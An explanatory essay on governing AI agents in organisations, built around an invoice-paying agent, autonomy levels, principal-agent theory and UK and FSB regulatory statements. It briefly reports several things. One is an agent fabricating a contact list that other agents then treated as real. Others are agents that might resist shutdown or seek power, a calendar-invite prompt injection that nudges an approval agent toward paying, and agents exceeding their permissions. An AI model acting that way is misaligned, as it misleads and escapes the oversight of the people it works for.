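# Governing AI agents that act on their own inside organisations

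## What an AI agent is and what it means to govern one

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools. A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it choose the next action, such as querying a database, sending an email or submitting a payment, and then carries out that action. Companies and public bodies now use agents to change code, move data, write to customers and pay bills. The company that builds the model or the agent is its developer, and the organisation that uses the agent to act on its behalf is the deployer.

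Governing an agent means deciding what it may do in the deployer's name, who monitors it, what it must be unable to do, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. People disagree about how much new effort this takes. Some think the matter is urgent and that organisations are handing over power faster than they can supervise it. Others reply that a firm is already responsible for what its software does, so existing law and ordinary management will be enough. Still others doubt that agents matter enough, socially or economically, to deserve the attention.

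### How an agent works

Suppose that a wholesaler of plumbing parts uses an agent to read invoices from suppliers, check them against its orders and pay them. A supplier bills it £1,240 for 40 valves at £31 each. The agent's software gives the language model the goal (pay every valid invoice by its due date), the text of the invoice, and a list of tools with a description of each. The model responds with a request to look up the order. The software runs the lookup and returns an order for 40 valves at that price. The model then requests the delivery record, which shows that only 36 arrived. It next requests an email to the supplier, who replies that the other four came on a later van. A second check of the delivery record confirms this, and the model requests the payment.

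An agent works by repeating that cycle of model, tool call, result and next step. *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). The loop ends when the model signals that the job is done, when it gets stuck and turns to a person, or when it reaches a stopping condition such as a maximum number of rounds. *Governing AI Agents*, a legal study (Kolt, 2025), lists two resources besides tools: planning, in which the model splits a large task into smaller ones, and memory, which is storage outside the model that the agent can search. The model never accesses the bank directly. It produces a request, and ordinary software carries it out, so a check can be added between the two.

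Each result gives the agent a chance to correct an earlier mistake, but Anthropic warns of higher costs and compounding errors. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and no later step corrects its mistakes, it completes a twenty-step task without error only about 82% of the time.

Given the valve invoice, a chatbot would at most tell a clerk that the sums looked right, and the clerk would look up the order and pay. Kolt distinguishes tools, which a person uses for a narrow task and largely controls, from actors, which carry out a complex task to completion. A person who reads a chatbot's mistake may not act on it, but the invoice agent may already have paid by the time anyone notices its mistake.

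Scripted automation follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. For example, a script might put an invoice in a queue for a clerk if it differs from the delivery record, but that script would never have written to the supplier. Anthropic uses the term "workflows" for systems between scripts and agents, in which language models perform some of the steps but code fixes their order. It advises using the simplest arrangement that works and keeping agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. On that advice, most of the wholesaler's invoices don't need an agent, since a script can compare the order, delivery and bill. The agent is useful for the unusual cases, where its behaviour is also hardest to predict.

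### The invoice agent's tools, permissions and owner

The wholesaler receives about 2,000 invoices a month. It bought the agent from a software company, which built it on another company's model, so the agent has two developers and one deployer. The task is an ordinary one for an agent. Computer Weekly, reporting on Singapore's guidance for agents, gives processing payments without direct human intervention as an example of what they do.

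The agent's delegated authority is what the firm has permitted it to do in the firm's name. At the wholesaler, this differs from what the agent is technically able to do.

| Tool | What the agent's login allows | What the firm permits |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | Reading and sending any email | Reading invoices; writing to suppliers about their own invoices |
| Order and delivery records | Reading | Reading |
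| Supplier register, with bank details | Reading and editing | Reading |
| Bank payment portal | Paying up to £50,000 to any account | Paying up to £5,000 to an account in the register, if invoice, order and delivery agree within 2%; larger payments only after approval |

The firm created these gaps unintentionally when it gave the agent the only kind of login the register offers accounts staff. An auditor would object that this login breaks two rules. Least privilege requires that an agent get only the access its current task needs. Separation of duties requires that no single actor both start and approve a consequential action, but this login can change a supplier's bank account and then pay into it. The mailbox adds another difficulty because anyone who knows its address can send text that the agent will read.

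The agent's human owner is the firm's accounts payable manager. She must agree to any payment above £5,000 before it takes effect. This is called human approval. The bank holds smaller payments until four in the afternoon, and until then she can review the day's list and cancel any of them. This is called human monitoring, where the agent acts first while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. An audit log records what the agent did, with which permission and on whose instruction.

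### Autonomy levels

An agent's autonomy level is how far it may proceed before a person must decide, approve or check. Engineers have graded machines in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operating undersea equipment. It also cites the levels of driving automation, which regulators and industry both rely on. For agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the role that remains for the user.

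| Level | The user's role | An invoice agent at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work, while the agent helps on request | A clerk opens each invoice, asks the agent to find the order, and pays |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its tasks | The agent handles routine invoices and the clerk the disputed ones |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences, while the agent leads | The agent plans the week's payments and asks which suppliers come first |
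| 4 | Approver: steps in only at blockers and for specified actions | The agent pays, and stops for approval above £5,000 |
| 5 | Observer: reads the log and holds an off-switch | The agent pays everything, and the manager can only shut it down |

Feng and colleagues argue that this level is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of, which is their most important claim for governance. They imagine one agent working at all five levels with the same model, the same tools and the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3 the agent drafts a plan and rewrites it when the user objects. At level 4 it shows the plan for information only, and returns to the user when it meets a login screen or needs a password. At level 5 the user gets a finished report.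 This is a thought experiment, not a test, but it does show that the same agent can be set up to work with more or less user involvement.

They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, with high autonomy but low agency, while one with access to the whole bank may have to ask before every action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which builds on the same scale, concludes that whether a person must approve an action depends on the autonomy design, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. A payment that has reached a stranger's account is equally hard to recover whether or not the manager approved it. It therefore makes more sense to set levels for actions than for whole agents. The wholesaler's agent is at level 4 for large payments and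 close to level 5 for small ones, although the manager can cancel a single payment, whereas the observer in the scale can only switch the agent off.

Morris and colleagues, whose scale *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, separate autonomy from capability less cleanly. They tie autonomy to progress towards artificial general intelligence, with higher levels becoming attainable as systems grow more capable. The two views are compatible, because capability limits how much autonomy it is sensible to grant, but somebody still has to decide how much of that to use. There is some evidence that people use less than they could. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that among the longest sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, the time the agent worked before stopping had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the rise was smooth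 across releases of new models, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing ones could work with more autonomy than they exercise. The company was studying its own product, and session length is an indirect measure of autonomy, so the inference is suggestive at best.

Feng and colleagues write mostly about developers, who build the points at which an agent stops, though at level 4 the user specifies in advance which actions need approval. Inside an organisation, the deployer decides when an agent needs approval, within the limits of the developer's product. The wholesaler, for example, could lower its approval threshold from £5,000 to £500 without changing the agent or its model. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, likewise says that organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and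 its access to tools and data before putting it to work.

Checking an agent's level of autonomy from outside is harder. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs the agent, which avoids the cost and risk of letting it act. Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how the agent and user interact. They suggest giving the agent a user on standby and recording the least help it needs to reach a set standard. A weakness of their measure is that an agent may be rated at a lower level either because its designers made it stop for approval or because it cannot do the work.

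### Oversight, control and accountability

Oversight, one of the three parts of governance, concerns who watches the agent and when. At the wholesaler, the manager approves large payments and looks over the small ones in the afternoon. The log is also part of oversight.

Control means placing limits on the agent that hold whatever the model requests. A £5,000 payment limit at the bank would be a control because any larger payment would fail, whereas a written instruction to pay no more than £5,000 works only as long as the model follows it. The wholesaler has rather little control at present. The agent cannot alter the order records or pay more than £50,000 at a time, but everything else in the right-hand column of its permissions depends on the model following instructions.

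The accountable party is whoever must answer to the supplier who never got the money, to the auditor or to a court. Software cannot be that party. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) concludes that the ultimate principal, the party for whom the work is done, is always a human, who may be liable for what the agents do. Inside the wholesaler, the accountable person is the accounts payable manager. Contracts and the law determine how the loss is divided between the firm and the two developers.

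Approval, accountability, monitoring and limits on what an agent can do are separate things, but official guidance tends to conflate them. MDDI, for example, treats checkpoints for human approval as the way to make people "meaningfully accountable". But a manager can be accountable for 2,000 payments when she saw only 40 of them, and a junior clerk can approve a payment without ever being held accountable for it. A firm can also monitor an agent closely while leaving it able to empty the account between checks.

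### The principal–agent problem

Firms had trouble with delegation long before they had software. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons, the principals, engage another, the agent, to perform a service that involves delegating some decisions. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can respond with incentives and with monitoring. The agent can spend money on guarantees of good conduct, which economists call bonding. Some divergence remains even so, and its value in money is the residual loss. Together these make up the cost of delegating:

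agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Jensen and Meckling hold that it is generally impossible to ensure ideal decisions at zero cost, so a sensible principal stops monitoring when spending another pound on it would prevent less than a pound of loss. For the wholesaler, this depends on verification cost, the cost of finding out whether an agent's work is right. If a clerk needs six minutes to check a payment, checking all 2,000 takes 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job. Checking one in ten takes 20 hours and leaves 1,800 payments unexamined.

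The theory still applies when the agent is a program that may have no interests of its own. Economists trace the problem to differing aims and unequal information, and unequal information is enough to cause it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that an agent whose incentives match the principal's exactly can still act against the principal's wishes if the two know different things. Conversely, in the idealised model, when both have the same information, a well-designed contract can get an agent with different aims to act as the principal wishes. The invoice agent has read every message from a supplier and the manager has read almost none, so she is less informed whatever the agent's aims.

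*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) rejects the objection that better technology will close this gap by letting one system observe another completely. This is partly because a view of an agent's internal states would not reliably reveal its intent, and partly because monitoring takes money and effort. The second reason is more persuasive, because a principal who could check everything without money or effort would have much less reason to delegate.

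The incentives that employers use to govern people may not work on AI agents. Employers offer people bonuses and shares so that they care about results, and threaten them with fines or harsher penalties. Kolt observes that such measures work on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that programming it into them would be self-defeating, because an agent that valued its own money would acquire the conflict of interest that the incentives are meant to fix. He adds that the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation. A bonus might make a disloyal executive more loyal, but it would not help an AI agent read an unfamiliar invoice correctly. Kolt also cites research on AI systems that seek power, so his argument does not rule out agents that pursue aims nobody gave them.

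A firm can switch off an AI agent without notice or severance, but dismissal is a weaker means of control over an agent than over an employee. Much of its value lies in the fear of it, which keeps other employees honest, and a program that does not value its position has no such fear. Switching off an agent may also disrupt the firm's payments if they depend on it, and Kolt adds the case of agents that can resist a shutdown. Replacement is less effective too, because a fresh copy of the same model has the same faults, whereas a new employee is a different person.

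For a similar reason, the threat of a bad reputation doesn't deter the invoice agent, though a bad reputation can drive away the developer's customers. Fines and lawsuits likewise affect only the people and companies behind the software.

Monitoring, in the broad sense that Jensen and Meckling gave the word, still works when the agent is software. They counted budget restrictions and operating rules as monitoring, so a ceiling at the bank qualifies. In some respects an AI agent is easier to monitor than a clerk. Kolt notes that developers can design it to record its own activities automatically, and that researchers can run experiments on it that would be impossible with people. The wholesaler could put the valve invoice through a test copy of its agent a thousand times, with small changes, and count the wrong payments. The log of tool calls shows what the agent did, but the reasons the model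 gives as it works may not reflect how it arrived at the payment.

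## The case that governing agents is urgent

People who call for urgent action worry that firms, to save money, will hand power to agents before anyone has checked how they behave, and will then find the arrangement hard to undo. They accept that a firm can limit an agent and record what it does. Researchers had set out most of this case by 2023, when agents could do much less than they can now.

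### Two papers from 2023

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wrote for researchers who study fairness and accountability in algorithms, and urged them to anticipate the harms of agents instead of documenting them afterwards. They list four characteristics that give a system more agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without being told how
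- directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no person in between
- goal-directedness: it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective
- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over a long period

The wholesaler's invoice agent has much of the first two. It wrote to the supplier about the four missing valves without being told to, and it pays small bills without first getting approval.

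Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, but they insist that people remain responsible. They expected firms to deploy more agentic systems because a system that needs less human help costs less to run, and they saw few regulations that would prevent it. They considered whether frequent failures would deter firms, but thought hype and heavy investment would outweigh that caution.

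In the same year, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed seven practices for governing agents in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI. The practices include testing an agent for its particular task, requiring approval for high-stakes actions and ensuring that someone can always switch the agent off. They argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. OpenAI sells the technology, and Shavit and colleagues are hopeful about its benefits, but they don't claim that the benefits outweigh the risks. They also warn that the seven practices are not enough, since none of them protects an agent from attackers who hijack it.

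### How agents cause harm

An agent's mistakes have real-world effects. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary on China's May 2026 agent policy, describes a more ordinary case in which a customer service agent that should only look up orders issues refunds because its permissions are too broad. The commentary also describes a prompt injection in which a calendar invitation makes an approval agent more likely to approve payments.

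Testing catches only some of this. Shavit and colleagues describe a company that built an agent to troubleshoot problems on Amazon's cloud service and tested it separately on gathering information, calculating and reasoning. An agent could pass all three and still fail to chain the steps together, or it could meet a situation no tester had thought of.

Agents also work faster than people can check them. The wholesaler's agent handles about 100 invoices on a working day. If the manager spends fifteen minutes on the afternoon list, she has nine seconds for each payment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, calls this problem oversight saturation. Reviewers come to trust the output and stop forming their own view of it. Repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex, and in time they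 may lose the skill to spot an error. The manager may not notice this, because most payments she approves are correct. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) concludes that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep pace, and that oversight must become continuous and rely on technology. But speed matters less when an action can be delayed. The wholesaler's bank holds small payments until four o'clock, so the manager has the same chance to cancel one whether the agent spent a second or an hour on it.

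Another danger is that copies of one agent share its flaws, so twenty copies are likely to misread the same invoice in the same way. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a lender whose loan approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle those cases. If every copy fails at once, the staff face a hundred times their usual work and lending stops. An employee worried about such a failure would struggle to justify paying for spare staff before it happened.

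Buying a second model from another company provides a useful check on the first, but it is only a partial remedy because the two models' errors aren't independent. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

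Agents can also pass errors to each other. Reid and colleagues report a study of three agents working in sequence, in which the first planned a task, the second carried it out and the third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. The report also describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025 an OpenAI model, o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there wasn't one. The mistake wasted only time, but an invented supplier in a shared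 register could cost an organisation money.

Permissions can leak between agents in a similar way. Suppose the wholesaler adds a purchasing agent with no access to the bank. This agent could ask the invoice agent to pay a bill, and the invoice agent might treat the request as a proper instruction. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and Reid and colleagues note that it is not specific to AI. Language models are prone to it because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

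Finally, responsibility can spread across so many parties that nobody can say who authorised a step. In the cheesecake example, the developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval, the user could have kept the purchasing to himself, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent, so each can blame the others. Reid and colleagues distinguish two questions that an investigator may be unable to answer. The first is which agent caused the harm. There may be no answer if the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. The second is on whose authority the agent acted. Firms usually lose track of that for ordinary reasons, such as a shared login or a log that omits who made the request. Existing identity standards can close those gaps, so poor record-keeping explains much of this last problem.

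### Which failures are familiar and which are new

Reid and colleagues accept much of the argument that ordinary management is enough. Organisations have long coordinated imperfect people by narrowing each person's permissions, separating duties, keeping audit trails and vetting suppliers. The report advises extending these practices to agents instead of inventing new ones. On this view, giving the invoice agent a login with too much access is a familiar mistake that a firm could also make with a new clerk.

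They argue that other failures are new because agents break assumptions that hold for employees. A mistake can spread through a system of agents before anyone can step in, one flaw can recur in every copy of an agent, and messages between agents can drift into forms that people cannot read. Speed and identical copies are new only in comparison with employees, since a faulty payroll program also makes the same error on every payslip within seconds. But the payroll program follows fixed steps that a tester can go through, while an agent has discretion and may choose different steps tomorrow.

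That discretion also makes the familiar remedies harder to apply. *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, a 2026 Brookings Institution article by Signé and Yee Amezaga, describes how agents strain existing models of governance. According to 虎嗅网's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, the central question used to be what a model had said, but with agents it becomes what the system did, why someone allowed it and who should answer for it. The same account says that an agent saves no time if its permissions are too narrow, and may reach its goal in a way nobody expected if they are too broad. Least privilege is simple to state for a clerk whose tasks the firm can list, but the firm has to guess which tasks will come up for an agent that decides for itself to write to a supplier.

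A single firm also has limited power over the systems its agents deal with. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers: those that one organisation governs, those that several organisations run under shared rules, and those in open environments with no common authority. In each successive tier, more of the necessary controls are outside the firm's reach. A firm may be in a higher tier than it thinks. If the valve supplier uses an agent to answer its email, the wholesaler's agent is already dealing with a system that the wholesaler cannot inspect or switch off. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a 2026 workshop held with Brookings, says that current frameworks are not equipped for the risks of such systems.

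Inside organisations, these risks still lie mostly in the future. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and report that as of mid-2026 firms rarely connect agents to each other deliberately. The main exception is coding, where one agent splits a task among several others. The evidence is limited, since they thank only ten people for describing industry practice. But their report is about the danger of connected agents, so they probably had little reason to understate how common such connections are.

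### The argument from timing

A firm can easily narrow an agent's permissions before the agent starts work. Two years later, the wholesaler may have let two clerks go and built its month-end routine around the agent. Removing the agent's permission to edit the supplier register might then break a task that nobody had recorded as depending on it, and the remaining staff may have forgotten how to do the work by hand. Shavit and colleagues consider the extreme case and ask whether an agent could become so embedded that shutting it down would be prohibitively expensive, as it would be for the banking system or the electricity grid.

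Competition makes it harder for firms to go slowly. In another of their examples, a software company believes that its rival is using unsupervised coding agents to release features faster. The company does the same because it fears losing customers, even though the agents occasionally write serious security flaws. Every firm ends up with vulnerable code, including those that would have preferred to go slower. Chan and colleagues describe a similar drift across society, in which separate groups each delegate a little more to agents and none sees enough risk in its own decision to hold back.

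Some safeguards should therefore be in place early. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared systems for tracing an agent's actions to the people behind it and for detecting and remedying harm, to prepare society for more advanced agents. Governments have begun to respond after several months of security incidents during the testing of new models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the UN General Assembly planned an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026.

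The record since 2023 supports the argument only in part. Agents have become much more capable. According to the Chinese account of the Brookings article, their accuracy on computer tasks has risen from 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of the human average. They have also spread inside firms, partly because suppliers now build them into everyday office software. But Reid and colleagues found that firms tightly restrict the agents that deal with customers, because they fear for their reputation or answer to a regulator. Chan and colleagues had expected the pressure to deploy agents to overwhelm this caution, but it has not yet done so for customer-facing agents.

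Acting early is risky too, because rules written before a technology settles may fit it badly. The case for acting early is therefore most convincing for measures that are easy to introduce now and hard to add later, such as giving each agent its own login and a named owner. It is weaker for detailed rules about networks of agents, which few firms have built.

### Surveys of a governance gap

Supporters of urgent action also cite a survey finding that 82% of executives plan to adopt agents within one to three years. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, reports this figure and concludes that experimentation with agents is outpacing mature oversight.

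The percentage cannot establish that conclusion, because it measures executives' plans to buy agents, not how well their firms will supervise them. A researcher would have to compare the agents in use with the controls on them to find a gap, and repeat the comparison later to show that it was widening. Executives' plans are also a poor guide to the number of agents, because some executives may be counting chatbots or automation that do not act on their own but are sold as AI agents, a practice called agent washing. Capgemini has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since firms that feel unprepared are likely customers for a consultancy. This does not prove the conclusion wrong, but it is a reason to seek independent evidence.

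Asking executives whether their oversight is mature would not settle the matter either, because a manager who approves payments by reflex may sincerely report that a person reviews every one. Reid and colleagues describe a better test, which is to slip known errors in among the items awaiting approval and count how many the reviewers catch. The wholesaler could add ten false invoices to a month's work and learn more from the result than from any questionnaire. A survey of many firms that combined such tests with an inspection of logins and logs would be good evidence of whether there is a gap.

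### The case against full autonomy

Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, make the most far-reaching proposal, that some agents should not exist at all. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), ranks systems on five levels by how much the model controls what a program does. At the first level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model picks which branch of the program to follow; at the third, which tool to call; and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, the only level that counts as fully autonomous, the model writes and runs new code beyond any constraints set in advance.

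The argument depends on what a developer can still prevent. At the first four levels, people decide which functions exist, so they can block all communication with outsiders, for example. An agent that creates its own functions can get around that block in ways its developers did not foresee, and might override human control altogether. Mitchell and colleagues examined how rising autonomy affects 14 values, such as safety and efficiency, and found that the risks to safety, privacy and security all grow. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and the error was discovered only because people compared different warning systems. They recommend semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

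Mitchell and colleagues worked from product descriptions, news reports and earlier research. They did not measure harm at each level of autonomy, so their claim that risk rises with autonomy rests on plausible reasoning. They also find that helpfulness, efficiency and relevance can all improve as autonomy increases, which complicates their conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit. They acknowledge that some people want fully autonomous systems to understand human intelligence, or hope that artificial general intelligence would help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They respond that people should keep some control even over such a system.

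The proposed ban is narrower than the paper's title suggests. For small payments, the invoice agent is near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, but it uses only the tools the wholesaler gave it, so Mitchell and colleagues would not call it fully autonomous. A coding agent is a harder case because it writes and runs new code all day. Whether the ban covers it depends on how firmly it is confined, for instance to a sealed copy of the firm's software with no internet connection.

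Critics of a general ban reply that it gives up benefits where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. Suppose the wholesaler's agent also files its 2,000 monthly invoices into folders and misplaces 1% of them. Correcting those 20 invoices at three minutes each would take an hour, while having a clerk approve every filing at thirty seconds each would take almost 17 hours. Shavit and colleagues similarly say that the benefits of restricting an agent must be balanced against the usefulness it loses. Reid and colleagues allow that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the potential harm is minor, and the World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) advises defining an agent's capabilities according to the context in which it operates.

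This reply is persuasive for filing and for code that an agent writes in a sealed copy. It doesn't help with payments to strangers or the release of private data, which nobody can take back. Chan and colleagues also point out that low-stakes decisions can together do serious harm. They cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States, though each rent it set could have looked unremarkable. A firm that relies on reversibility therefore has to check the combined effect of its agent's small actions, as well as whether it can undo each one.

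## The case that existing law and ordinary management are enough

Most people who oppose special rules for agents accept that agents make mistakes. They argue that organisations have always relied on people and machines that make mistakes, and that the usual controls catch a wrong payment whatever caused it. An accounts department that checks its records against the bank statement every month will find a duplicate payment whether a tired clerk, a dishonest clerk or an agent made it.

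Legal duties also tend to fall on the firm whatever tool it uses. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, published guidance for businesses that use agents. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (2026), consumer protection law applies to an agent's conduct as it does to a person's, with fines of up to 10% of global annual turnover. If a shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that she cannot return a faulty kettle, the shop is in the same position as if an employee had told her.

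A call centre manager would recognise most of what the CMA asks for. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* lists regular human-led reviews of how agents handle prices, refunds and complaints. If an agent's results break the rules, the firm must promptly correct the workflow.

### The cost of a special regime

A separate law for agents would overlap with rules that already apply. Four UK regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the communications regulator Ofcom. The law firm Ashurst, commenting on a DRCF paper, imagines a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data on a streaming platform, which could involve all four at once. Creating a regulator for agents would add a fifth. But the existing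 arrangement also has a weakness, because a firm may have to reconcile the four regulators' demands by itself. Ashurst advises firms to assess an agent against all of these demands at the design stage.

Banks have made the most detailed argument against duplication. In July 2026, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body for large financial firms, wrote to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The GFMA asked the FSB to make clear that firms can rely on their existing frameworks for risk, cybersecurity, privacy and suppliers where these already achieve the intended result. It complained that regulators already differ on matters as basic as definitions, which is expensive for banks that operate in many countries. It also warned that rigid expectations written for one technology would quickly go out of date.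 For instance, a rule written for chatbots might require a warning beside every answer, which would do nothing about an agent that pays a bill without showing anyone any text.

GFMA represents firms that would bear the cost of new rules, so its preference is unsurprising. But the problem it describes does appear on a small scale in private contracts. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* reports that many large corporate buyers now forbid their suppliers to use agentic AI at all. Such a clause would stop a supplier from using an agent for its own invoicing, even if the agent never accessed the buyer's data. A clause about the buyer's data would have covered the dangerous uses and still allowed the invoicing.

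### The UK regulators' statements

Four UK regulators relied on existing rules in a joint statement in autumn 2026. Poultney (2026) reported on 2 November that organisations that deploy agents remain responsible for how they use them and for complying with the law. The statement mainly concerns personal agents, which shop and deal with businesses on a consumer's behalf. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators welcomed these agents but warned that they may "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones". They asked businesses to consider how consumers give an agent permission to act and how they can put things right if something goes wrong.

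On 16 November the DRCF wrote to ministers. According to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the letter shows that the regulators expect firms bringing personal agents to the UK to contact them early, meet the applicable requirements before launch and check later changes against those requirements. They also want businesses considering commercial deals with agent providers to contact them early.

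The regulators soon had a case to work on when Meta launched Muse, a personal agent. By 24 November Meta had amended its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO. Neither step required a new law, which supports relying on existing powers. But Meta cooperated, so it is hard to tell how well those powers would work against a company that refused.

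The FCA's own statement of 24 November is the most relevant to firms that use agents internally. According to a summary by the payments news site The Paypers, a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built an AI system or bought it. A bank would therefore still be responsible if a supplier had chosen its agent's settings. According to the same summary, the firm must also show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress.

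The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. A bank will need to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. The wholesaler could face a similar question if the valve supplier's agent wrote to say that the supplier's bank details had changed.

Little of this applies directly to the wholesaler, whose agent deals only with suppliers, but the wholesaler could still find it useful to answer the FCA's questions about autonomy, risks and controls. The wholesaler also has duties under data protection law, because its invoice mailbox will contain the names and bank details of sole traders. Legal 500 points out that giving a personal agent access to an inbox may involve processing data about people who have never used the service. The same applies to the sole traders who write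 to the wholesaler.

The statements also imply that a firm should review an agent whenever its powers change, even if its purpose stays the same. Legal 500 recommends putting this in the contract with the supplier. A retailer might let an agent check an order's status, but want to separately assess an update that lets it request a refund. The contract should therefore specify which changes require notice, testing or approval, and who can suspend a feature.

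The regulators don't claim that existing law has settled everything. Malcolm (2026), an ICO director, acknowledges in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that consumer agents raise "novel questions" about how the law applies, for example when an agent's permission to access data keeps changing. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. The FCA notes that Parliament decides which activities it regulates. An agent that begins by explaining household spending and later arranges loans may move into regulated activity after launch. Supporters of existing law can accept all this, because guidance on how an old duty applies is much less of a burden than a new regime.

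### The Financial Stability Board and "synthetic employees"

In November 2024 the FSB took a similar view of AI in finance as a whole. It found that existing frameworks addressed many of the vulnerabilities but that more work might be needed to make them comprehensive, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. The FSB then advised firms directly in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft published on 10 June that offered a menu of 12 practices.

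Four of the FSB's twelve practices apply to the whole organisation and cover the board's strategy and oversight, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight apply to each use of AI and cover risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. The practices are not binding, though the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). The FSB also lists the risks of not adopting AI, such as weaker fraud detection.

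Much of this would suit any complex software a bank might buy. The advice specific to agents is mostly in the practice on human oversight. The FSB suggests giving each agent its own identifier and defining which actions it may never take and which need a person's approval. For payments, it suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, and having a person carry out the transaction instead of giving the agent direct access to the payment system. Its last suggestion is that firms, as they use more agents, adapt their human resources controls "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees".

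The FSB thought agents were harder to supervise than staff. In the same draft it called them "a distinct challenge for human oversight", as The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports. It said an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, it concluded that another AI agent may sometimes have to help with the monitoring.

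The FSB (2026) lists about 120 responses, including some from JPMorgan Chase, Visa, the Bank of Russia and several private individuals. GFMA broadly supported the practices but objected to the phrase "synthetic employees". It accepted that some controls on agents may resemble those on employees, and argued that firms should focus on accountability, traceability and oversight in proportion to risk. It also asked the FSB not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight, because automated checks may work better for low-risk internal tasks.

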